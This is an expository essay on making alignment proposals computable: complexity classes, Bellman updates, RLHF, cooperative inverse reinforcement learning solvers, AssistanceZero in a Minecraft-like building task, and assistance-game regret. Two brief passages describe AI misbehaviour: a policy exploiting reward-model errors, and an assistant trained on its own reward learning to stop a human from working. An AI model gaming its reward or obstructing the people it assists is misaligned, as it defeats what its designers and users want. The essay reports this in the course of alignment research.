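# Turning idealized alignment proposals into tractable algorithms

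## What does it take to turn an alignment proposal into an algorithm?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In experimental alignment research, engineers train a model, watch how it misbehaves, and change the training. In mathematical work, researchers define how an ideal agent would choose and prove that it has some desirable property, without yet addressing how long a computer would need to run it. Running it would often take far too long, and some ideal agents can't be computed at all.

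Four proposals began this way. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats a person and a robot as players with the same goal, which only the person knows at the start. A quantilizer picks at random among the better-scoring options from a trusted source, such as records of human behavior, instead of taking the best-scoring one. Impact penalties lower an agent's score in proportion to how much its actions change the world. Logical induction assigns prices to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit at bounded risk.

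### Five stages

People who say that a proposal "works" can mean quite different things, so it helps to separate five stages that a proposal can reach.

1. Defined: a precise statement fixes what the agent should do in every case.
2. Computable: some program produces the answer in finite time, however long that takes.
3. Polynomial-time: the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.
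4. Scaled: the method works with neural networks on large problems.
5. Deployed: developers use it in systems that serve the public.

Even the first stage is harder to reach than it looks. The Alignment Forum's *unbounded analysis* gives the example of a theorist who says a chess program should evaluate the "ideal goodness" of each move. A programmer could write the code that draws the board and reads the moves, but not the code that evaluates them, because the theorist hasn't defined ideal goodness or given any way to work it out.

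AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally rational agent, passes this test. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the whole agent as a one-line formula. The agent considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no program on any machine can carry out the formula. A cut-down variant, AIXI-tl, reaches the second stage. As Yudkowsky (2015) describes it, AIXI-tl considers only hypotheses up to a length l that run within a time t, so it needs a vast but bounded amount of computing power.

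Chess shows how long it can take to turn an idealized algorithm into a practical one. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching every legal continuation of the game. The search is finite because the rules force a draw after enough moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no computer could finish it. It took another 47 years and several new ideas before Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and Deep Blue did not play perfectly either.

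To see why there is a delay, suppose one method needs n³ steps to solve a problem of size n, another needs 3ⁿ, and a computer performs a billion steps per second.

| n | n³ steps | 3ⁿ steps | Time for 3ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 59,049 | 0.06 milliseconds |
| 20 | 8,000 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 seconds |
| 30 | 27,000 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 2.4 days |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385 years |
| 50 | 125,000 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 23 million years |

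The n³ method finishes the last row in about a tenth of a millisecond. Better hardware barely helps the 3ⁿ method. A computer a thousand times faster raises the largest n it can handle by about six, while the n³ method can handle problems ten times as large.

This is why theorists draw the line between polynomial growth (n, n², n³) and exponential growth (2ⁿ, 3ⁿ). Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the example of a computer that looks for a proof by checking every string of 1,000 binary symbols. The procedure is certain to end, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the computer finished. Aaronson concedes that the line is imperfect, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient and one that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps does not, although the second would be much faster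 in practice. Such cases are rare enough that most theorists accept the rule. Still, a polynomial bound is good evidence, but not proof, that a method is tractable, meaning that the computation it needs stays practical on problems of useful size.

Proposals also don't have to pass through the stages in order. Engineers often get a method to work with large neural networks even though nobody has shown that it finds the best answer in polynomial time, or at all.

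### States, rewards and the Bellman update

Most of the proposals use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from rewards. One small example, adapted from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is enough to introduce those terms.

A robot stands in a column of five cells and can move up or down. The episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. The robot earns 1 point for entering the bottom cell and nothing otherwise. Its position is the state, "up" and "down" are the actions, and the points are the reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "always go down". Researchers call this setup a Markov decision process because what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

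Future rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 now, and a point two steps later is worth 0.81. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. Under the best policy, which is to head down, "down" has a Q-value of 1 in the cell just above the bottom. In the middle cell, "down" is worth 0.9, while "up" is worth only 0.729 because the robot would have to come back.

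A computer could find these numbers by trying every policy. With three inner cells and two actions in each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies, which are easy to check. With 50 inner cells there are 2⁵⁰, about a million billion, and adding a third action such as "stay" raises that to 3⁵⁰, the last row of the table.

The Bellman update avoids this. It computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it:

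value of a state = the largest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + 0.9 × value of the next state)

If the robot's next state is partly random, the update uses the average value of the possible next states. The computer starts with a guess of zero for every cell and repeatedly applies the update to all of them. The lowest inner cell reaches its correct value, 1, after one round, the middle cell reaches 0.9 after two, and the upper cell reaches 0.81 after three. Further rounds change nothing. Solving a column of 50 inner cells takes 50 rounds over 50 cells and two actions, or 5,000 small calculations, instead of an evaluation of a million billion policies. In general, each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor, so with a factor of 0.9, about 44 rounds cut the error to under a hundredth of its original size.

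The update therefore moves many decision problems from the second stage to the third, using an amount of computation polynomial in the number of states and actions. But the number of states can grow exponentially. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a situation, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than any computer can visit. The update also requires the programmer to know how the world responds to each action. When the programmer doesn't know this, reinforcement learning estimates values or policies from experience instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the choice between values and policies as the basic division among the field's algorithms. Neural networks can also estimate the value of a state the agent has never encountered from its resemblance to other states.

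Suppose the point is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom, and the robot cannot see which. After every move, a sensor indicates one end and is right four times out of five. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because part of the state is hidden, and the agent must act on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. The robot starts at 50 percent for "bottom". One reading of "bottom" raises that to 80 percent, and a second raises it to 94 percent.

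A good plan must now specify an action after every possible series of readings. In a long column, a plan for three moves involves one decision at the start, two after the first reading and four after the second. With two options for each of these seven decisions, there are 128 possible plans. For five moves there are about 2.1 billion, and for ten moves the number of plans has 308 digits. Clever methods discard most of the plans early, but Murphy still calls the exact solution "wildly intractable" in general.

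POMDPs matter for alignment because the hidden part of the state can be what a person wants. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives the example of a robot in a kitchen. The robot can see which ingredients are ready but not whether the person is making a sandwich or tomato soup, so it has to infer the recipe from what the person prepares next.

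### Reward models and human feedback

In the column of cells, the programmer wrote down the reward. Nobody can write down a formula for how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models train a second model to estimate it. This reward model takes a text and returns a number estimating how much people would like it. To train it, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model's scores are adjusted until they predict these choices. In the usual formula, an answer that scores one point above another is predicted to be chosen 73 percent of the time.

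Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such a model for training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions by imitating good examples. They then collect human comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action, so an episode typically lasts a single step. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

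The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. A model that pushes the score too high will start to exploit the reward model's errors, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. They measure this movement with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs and averages the difference.

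RLHF has reached the fifth stage. Researchers applied it to Atari games in 2017 and to language models from 2019, and OpenAI and Anthropic later used it to train ChatGPT and Claude. It is now one part of a longer training process. RLHF reached this stage without a theorem showing that the resulting model does what people want, so it is a useful comparison for proposals that started from such a theorem.

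### Three ways to make an ideal cheaper

When an idealized proposal takes too much computation to run, one option is to look for structure in the problem that makes part of the work unnecessary. Alpha-beta pruning, one of the ideas that came between Shannon and Deep Blue, skips lines of play that a sensible opponent would never allow, yet it chooses a move exactly as good as the full search would. Similarly, Malik and colleagues prove that their shortcut in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning still produces an optimal policy. This approach is the most attractive one when it is available, because it fully preserves the original guarantee. But it only works when the problem has the right structure, and it may not reduce the computation enough. Even at its best, alpha-beta pruning leaves a search that grows exponentially with the number of moves ahead.

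Approximation is available far more often. A computer can play out a policy many times and average the rewards, keep values for a sample of beliefs instead of all of them, or train a neural network to estimate the values. With plain averaging, the guarantee becomes a margin of error that shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many samples. With neural networks, the guarantee may disappear. Murphy notes that Q-learning, a standard way to learn Q-values from experience, can diverge once a network replaces the table of values. Researchers then have to rely on experiments, which can only cover the situations they thought to test.

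The remaining option is to weaken the proposal's requirements. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays a game where each side gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate too. Two FairBots cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But the search for a proof has no limit, so against some opponents it might never stop. A later version, FairBot_k, considers only proofs of up to k symbols and always finishes. Two copies of it cooperate once k is large enough, but how large k must be is listed as an open problem.

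Logical induction also weakens the ideal's requirement. A perfect reasoner would know every consequence of its assumptions at once, whereas a logical inductor only has to keep traders with polynomial-time strategies from making unlimited profit at bounded risk. The resulting guarantee is fully proved, but it is weaker than the ideal's. The proof does not show that this weaker guarantee still provides the safety that made the ideal attractive, which would take a separate argument.

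## Why was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning so hard to compute, and what did a new update rule change?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a robot watches a person's behavior and infers the reward function behind it. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) identified two problems with using IRL to learn what people want. First, a robot that adopts the reward function of someone who craves coffee will want coffee itself, when it should want to bring that person some. Second, IRL assumes that the person acts as efficiently as possible, as if the robot weren't there. Someone who makes coffee that way never shows the robot where the spare supplies are, or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

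Their alternative was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which later authors also call an assistance game.

### The game

A CIRL game has two players, a human and a robot. Its definition consists of:

- a set of world states, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human, A_H, and another for the robot, A_R
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
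- a set Θ of possible goals, where only the human sees the true goal, θ
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and θ
- the starting probabilities of states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor

In each round both players act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. The optimal solution is the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected total reward. The robot learns and the human teaches when doing so raises their shared reward, not because the definition requires it.

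Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. But a robot that sees two staples then makes 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas a robot that sees one of each makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore gains the human 4.1 on the robot's turn, after a loss of 0.02 on her own.

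In the best pair of policies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 and 0.55). An expert working alone would do this only when θ is exactly 0.5. IRL therefore assumes behavior that a sensible human would abandon once she knew a robot was learning from her.

### From two players to one

The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it. The robot's interpretation depends on what it expects her to do, which depends on what she expects of the robot, and so on. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) describes this as an infinite hierarchy of beliefs. Formally, a CIRL game is a decentralized POMDP, a problem in which several agents with different information must coordinate. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, 2 to the power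 2⁵ is about 4 billion, while 2 to the power 2⁶ is about 18 billion billion.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided this difficulty with an idea from control theory, which *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012) sets out in general form. The idea is to add an imaginary coordinator who knows what the human and the robot both know, but not the human's goal. In each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a decision rule, which assigns an action to every goal she might have. In a kitchen, the rule might be "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her real goal, and the coordinator learns about that goal from what she prepares.

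There is now a single decision-maker, so the problem is an ordinary POMDP. Its states combine the world state with the goal, its actions pair a decision rule with a robot action, and its observations are the human's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that every pair of policies in the game has a counterpart in this POMDP that earns the same reward. They also prove that some optimal pair depends only on the current world state and the robot's belief about the goal, so neither player has to remember the whole history. The world state and this belief are enough because the goal is the only private information. In a general decentralized POMDP, the coordinator would also have to track everything each player had privately observed.

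The difficulty reappears in the number of actions. A decision rule picks one of |A_H| actions for each of |Θ| goals, so there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible rules. Each rule can be paired with any of the robot's |A_R| actions, which makes |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R| joint actions. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen experiments, two ingredients give each player three actions: prepare one ingredient, prepare the other, or do nothing. Two possible recipes then lead to 3² × 3 = 27 joint actions, and each additional recipe triples that number, so six recipes lead to 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187.

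### Computing the human's reply

Malik and colleagues noticed that a solver can ignore nearly all of these decision rules. The human knows her goal, so once the robot's plan is fixed, the solver can calculate her best response.

To see how this works, start with the way a standard POMDP solver represents a plan. A plan σ tells the robot to take an action a_R now and then to follow a further plan, σ(a_H), that depends on what the human does. The solver stores the plan's value V(σ, s) for every state s, where the state includes the goal. The ordinary Bellman update computes this value as

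V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′, a_H | s, a_R) × V(σ(a_H), s′)

Here R(s) is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over the human's actions and the possible next states s′. The difficult term is P, which includes the probability that the human takes each action. A programmer can't specify this probability in advance because the human's choice depends on the robot's plan. The coordinator deals with this by trying every decision rule.

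But the solver works backwards from the final round. By the time it evaluates a plan, it already has the values of all the plans that could follow. For each state, it can therefore compute what each of the human's actions is worth to her:

Q_H(s, a_H, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × V(σ(a_H), s′)

T is the probability of the next state given both actions, which belongs to the definition of the game. A rational human takes the action with the highest Q-value, so the modified update is

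V(σ, s) = R(s) + γ × (the largest Q_H(s, a_H, σ) over all a_H)

A small case shows the update at work. The human wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes). Each player can prepare one unit per round, and there are two rounds. The robot's plan is to prepare meat first. If the human prepares nothing in the first round, it will then prepare bread, and otherwise it will prepare tomatoes. The right meal earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Without discounting, her possible first moves have these values:

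| Her goal | Tomatoes | Bread | Meat | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sandwich | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she wants soup, she can start with tomatoes or bread. If she wants a sandwich, she must do nothing, because bread would lead the robot to add tomatoes. The plan is worth 1 in both cases. The solver needed eight values to establish this, whereas the coordinator would have considered 4² = 16 decision rules for the same plan. With six recipes, the solver would need 24 values and the coordinator would consider 4⁶ = 4,096 rules.

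Malik and colleagues prove that value iteration, which applies the update repeatedly, still finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. The update discards only replies that are worse for the human than her best one, and since the players share a reward, discarding them never removes the best joint plan. They also prove that the update cuts the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The solver now chooses only among the robot's own actions, so in the kitchen with six recipes it considers 3 actions instead of 2,187.

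Both theorems depend on the human knowing everything relevant. If she were unsure of her own goal, her best reply would also depend on her beliefs, and the solver couldn't determine it from its stored values.

### How much faster it was

Malik and colleagues timed exact value iteration with each update in the kitchen with two ingredients. Their computer had 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Recipes | Joint actions, standard | Actions, modified | Time, standard | Time, modified |
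|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | 3 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 729 | 3 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | 3 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard method. Going from two recipes to three tripled the number of actions but multiplied the standard method's running time by 89.

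This is because a solver has to store plans, and the number of plans grows faster than the number of actions. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) gives the worst case. If there are N plans for the remaining rounds, the number of plans one round longer is the number of actions times N to the power of the number of observations. In this kitchen the robot can observe three different human actions, so 27 joint actions produce 27 × 27³, or about 530,000, two-round plans. With 81 joint actions there are 43 million plans, and with 243 there are 3.5 billion, each with a value for every state. The modified update reduces the number to 81 plans, however many recipes the human might have in mind. Solvers discard plans that are never the best choice, so the real numbers are lower, but this growth makes the memory failure at four recipes unsurprising.

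Exact methods can't handle much larger kitchens, so Malik and colleagues also added their update to two approximate solvers. Point-based value iteration, from Pineau and colleagues, computes values only at a selected set of beliefs. Given an hour, it solved kitchens with three and four ingredients using either update. With five ingredients, the standard version found a plan worth 0, while the modified version reached the highest possible value with five, six and seven.

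The modified version still has a guaranteed error bound. With rewards between 0 and 1, its error is at most the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest selected one, divided by (1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This bound is loose, since at γ = 0.95 it is 400 times that distance.

The other solver, POMCP, estimates values by simulating thousands of possible games. The modified version keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth to the human under each goal, and uses these estimates to choose the human's moves in later simulations. The estimates approach the true values as the number of simulations grows. With two recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified version solved kitchens with six and seven ingredients, while standard POMCP and FV-POMCP, a version for teams of agents, both failed.

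With four recipes and four ingredients, the advantage was smaller. The modified solver's average value was 0.63, compared with 0.43 for POMCP and 0.51 for FV-POMCP, but the margins of error overlapped. The solution times are much stronger evidence for the update than this comparison is.

Malik and colleagues repeated the test in a game where a human and a robot take turns driving a Mars rover, and only the human knows which rocks are valuable. Once the robot could take more than one step per turn, the other two solvers ran out of memory almost immediately. The modified solver found the optimal policy for two steps each within two hours.

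### Teaching

Once they could solve larger games, Malik and colleagues examined how the players behaved. They compared the CIRL solution with an IRL pair, in which the human acts as if the robot needed no teaching and the robot interprets her actions on that assumption. In kitchens with three ingredients, the CIRL pair always prepared the right meal, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time.

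The game with soup and a sandwich shows why. The human in the IRL pair picks at random among the ingredients that suit her recipe. Bread suits both recipes, so if she starts with bread, the robot may not know which one she wants. In the CIRL solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup.

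This signal, which nobody programmed, comes from the step that picks the human's best reply, as the "nothing" column in the earlier table shows. Researchers call her behavior pedagogic because she chooses actions partly for what they teach, and they call the robot pragmatic because it takes this into account when interpreting her actions.

But a game can have several equally good signaling conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The obvious convention matches the colors, but the reverse works just as well if both players follow it. Computing both policies together therefore relies on the real human using whichever convention the solver found. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognized this problem in 2016 and left it to later work.

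### Humans who make mistakes

The original reduction also assumes that the human always takes the best action. The modified update makes this assumption easy to relax by replacing the largest Q-value with an average of the Q-values, weighted by the probability that the human chooses each action. This takes no more computation than before, and it works with any model of the human in which her choices depend on her Q-values.

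A common model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ). The number β measures how reliably the human picks good actions. In the earlier table, doing nothing is worth 1 to the human who wants a sandwich, and the other three moves are worth 0. If β is 0, she chooses at random and does nothing 25 percent of the time. That rises to 48 percent if β is 1 and 98 percent if β is 5.

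Fisac and colleagues had already solved small CIRL games with Boltzmann-rational humans, but their method was more awkward because it was circular. The human's choices depended on the value of each action, those values depended on how the robot would update its beliefs, and the updates depended on the human's choices. Each step had to find a solution consistent with all three. Malik and colleagues avoid this circularity because a plan already lists the robot's response to every human action, so the solver can compute the plan's value without knowing the robot's beliefs.

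The earlier results depended heavily on the human. In a game with four recipes and β at 5, the CIRL pair cooked the right meal 97 percent of the time and the IRL pair 46 percent. With β at 1, the figures were 29 and 24 percent.

In practice a robot's model of the human will often be wrong, so Malik and colleagues also paired simulated humans with robots that expected them to behave differently. They used three ingredients, four recipes and four kinds of robot. Averaged over the robots, humans who taught succeeded 94 percent of the time if they were rational and 91 percent if they were Boltzmann-rational. Humans who didn't teach succeeded 70 percent of the time if they were rational and 41 percent if they were Boltzmann-rational.

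The robot's training mattered much less. A robot that expected a rational human who didn't teach still succeeded every time with one who taught. Averaged over all the humans, it scored 76 percent, about the same as the two robots that expected teaching. So most of the benefit in this test came from what the human did, which a robot's designer doesn't control.

A pilot study with 12 people gave some evidence that real people teach. Each person cooked with a CIRL robot and an IRL robot on a screen, with between two and five possible recipes. The CIRL robot did significantly better only with five recipes, although 10 of the 12 people preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, and 10 of the 12 had a technical background, so the study is weak evidence of how people would behave without such instructions.

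### What stayed expensive

The modified update removes the number of goals from the exponent, but the number of human actions remains. The human's actions are the robot's observations, and the number of observations is an exponent in the formula of Pineau and colleagues. Each added ingredient gives both players another action, so the worst case for three rounds after the modification rises from 1.6 million plans with two ingredients to 4.4 trillion with three. In the experiments, the modified method solved a kitchen with three ingredients in five seconds, while the standard method hadn't finished after two hours. Both methods slowed down far more when Malik and colleagues added ingredients than when they added recipes.

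Longer games require a lot of computation for the same reason. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm is known, and most theorists believe none exists. The update exponentially reduced the computation CIRL needs, but did not make it polynomial. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) still describes this kind of planning as intractable for a robot that has to respond while it works with someone.

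One class of games is much easier to solve. In these games, the human has at least one first action for every goal that signals only that goal, and can take it without being worse off. The robot then knows the goal after one action. An algorithm checks whether a game has this property and, if so, finds an optimal solution in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The method doesn't apply if one action is the best signal for two goals.

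The number of goals can still be a problem, even when it isn't in the exponent, because the solver stores a value for each goal. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) report in *AssistanceZero* that earlier work on assistance games, including that of Malik and colleagues, used around ten possible goals or fewer. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient algorithms for a repeated version of the game, with an approximate guarantee.

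### The need for a model of the human

An update rule can't supply the model of the human, and a robot with a wrong model can do worse than one with a simpler model. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is safer for a robot to expect people to teach it or to take their actions literally, as IRL does. They prove that a literal robot paired with a human who teaches always does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching paired with a human who doesn't teach. This is because teaching never makes a literal robot do worse, and a literal robot is by definition the best partner for a human who doesn't teach.

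They then tested the robots on data from 60 people who had moved through a grid of colored tiles. The robots had to infer which colors were dangerous. Some participants knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn a bonus based on the learner's score. Even with these participants, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the literal one.

One reason is that people vary, and the teaching model was the better description of only 70 percent of the participants who were trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This variation explains only part of the result, because the robot that expected teaching would still have beaten the literal robot at 90 percent accuracy. Giving the robot a model that predicted people's actions better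 didn't help it infer their goals.

Literal robots also have a weakness, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac demonstrate with building blocks. Two blocks are stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. The human wants both new blocks beside the stack, but the robot assigns an 80 percent probability to her wanting one beside it and one on top.

She places her block beside the stack. A literal robot reasons that someone with her goal would always do this and someone with the other goal would do it half the time, so its belief in her goal rises from 20 percent to 33 percent. It still thinks the other shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have put its block beside the stack, so nothing she does can get her the shape she wants. A robot that expects her to teach it would take her first move as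 a signal and finish the right shape.

This example assumes a human who signals almost perfectly, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac didn't test it on people. The data from Milli and Dragan are better evidence about how people behave, and those data favor the literal robot. But the blocks example shows that literal interpretation isn't always the safe choice either, especially when the robot starts fairly confident of the wrong goal.

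## Can assistance games be solved at the scale of real tasks?

Other early tests of assistance games were about as small as the kitchen experiments, with simple grids and goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Someone who wants help building a house or writing an essay could have any of an astronomical number of goals. The exact methods from 2018 store a value for every goal, so they can't be used on such tasks.

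### A building task with 10^400 goals

Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger assistance game in a simplified version of Minecraft. The human and the assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the human can see the plan of the house, so the assistant has to infer it from what the human builds. There are more than 10^400 possible plans.

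At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain a point for each change that brings the grid closer to the plan and lose a point for each change that takes it further away. The assistant needs little knowledge of the plan for some kinds of help, such as digging out a foundation that the human has outlined, but a lot for others, such as adding the final decorations.

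Laidlaw and colleagues began by fixing the human's policy. They trained a neural network to imitate recordings of people building houses, then looked for the assistant that worked best with this simulated human. Fixing the human's policy turns the game into a POMDP in which the plan is the hidden part of the state.

The first attempt used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO barely worked, because an untrained assistant puts most blocks in the wrong place and loses points, so it soon learns to build almost nothing. The shared reward also depends on what the human does, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's action helped.

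### Separating prediction from planning

Their alternative, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero looks ahead by simulating sequences of moves, which requires knowing where each move leads and what it earns. The Minecraft assistant knows neither, because the next state depends on the human's action and the reward depends on the hidden plan. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network to predict both. The network takes in the history of the game and has four outputs:

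- how promising each of the assistant's actions looks
- the total reward to expect from here on
- the probability of each block type at each location in the plan
- the probability of each action the human might take next

The third output makes 10^400 goals manageable. The network gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers, instead of one probability for every possible house. This is enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, because the score counts each location separately. If the network gives wood a 70 percent chance at an empty location, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At 40 percent, it is worth −0.2 points, so doing nothing is better.

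The assistant plans with a tree search, which repeats these steps many times:

1. Pick an action for the assistant, favoring those with high estimated values and promising ones that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the next state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plan.
4. Continue from there until the search reaches a new situation, and use the network's estimate of the reward still to come.
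5. Use the result to update the average value of every action along the way.

The assistant then favors the actions that the search tried most often. During training, the network learns to match the search's choices and the rewards that followed. It also learns to predict the plan and the human's actions, and the training program can check these predictions because it runs the simulation. The network can therefore learn something about houses even from a game in which the assistant did nothing useful, whereas PPO learns only from the noisy reward.

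Laidlaw and colleagues tested each assistant with the simulated human in 1,000 games, using houses that hadn't appeared in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or broke | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The best version of PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this setup is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant can gain reward by stopping the human from doing work the assistant could do itself.

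AssistanceZero did just as well with the tree search switched off after training. The search mattered because it gave the network good choices to learn from.

### Imitation and human participants

Laidlaw and colleagues also built two assistants that resemble commercial ones. The first learned from 10,000 simulated games to predict the human's next action and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does. The second started from the first and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant. They compared both with AssistanceZero using a more realistic simulated human, who needed 245 actions when working alone. The human needed 240 actions with the autocomplete assistant, 241 with the imitator and 179 with AssistanceZero.

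The imitator learned from only nine recorded games with the expert, so it might improve a great deal with more data. The experiments did not include a comparison with full RLHF, partly because people find it hard to judge whether a single action, such as one step to the left, was helpful.

In the study with real people, 16 participants each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. The order of the conditions varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that when they broke one or two wrong blocks to correct a mistake, AssistanceZero would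 break the other wrong blocks itself.

The study was small, with sixteen people and one type of task, but the difference between the two AI assistants was much larger than the margins of error (0.3 and 0.4 points).

AssistanceZero gives up the 2018 guarantees to scale. It takes the human's policy as given, so even a perfect solution would only be the best response to that simulated human, not the best pair of policies. It also estimates beliefs and values with a neural network whose errors nobody has bounded. One advantage of fixing the human's policy is that an assistant trained with imitations of people learns to respond to what people already do, instead of relying on them to share a solver's signaling convention.

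### What a learner can guarantee

Guarantees are still possible in simpler games. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a game of T rounds in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The preference can change from round to round. The assistant isn't given a model of the human, so the two have to learn to work together.

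The measure of success is assistance regret, the difference between what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned over all the rounds and what the players actually earned. Finding that pair by brute force is infeasible, because even ten preferences and ten actions for each player give 10²⁰ pairs.

The problem has a useful structure. Suppose an assistant can bring one of three toolboxes, and the human can only signal by ringing one of two bells. Each day she needs one of six tools, all equally likely. Box A holds tools 1, 2, 3 and 4, box B holds 1, 2 and 5, and box C holds 3, 4 and 6. The assistant's policy says which box each bell brings. Choosing that policy is the only difficult part, because once it is fixed, the human's best response is just to ring the bell that brings the tool she needs.

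Box C adds three tools to an empty menu but only one to a menu that already has box A. Functions with this kind of diminishing return are called submodular. Choosing the best addition at each step doesn't always produce the best menu. Here it picks A first and ends with five tools, while B and C together would cover all six. But efficient algorithms for submodular problems can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapt one that keeps a weighted mixture of menus, adjusts the weights after each round and picks a menu from the mixture at random.

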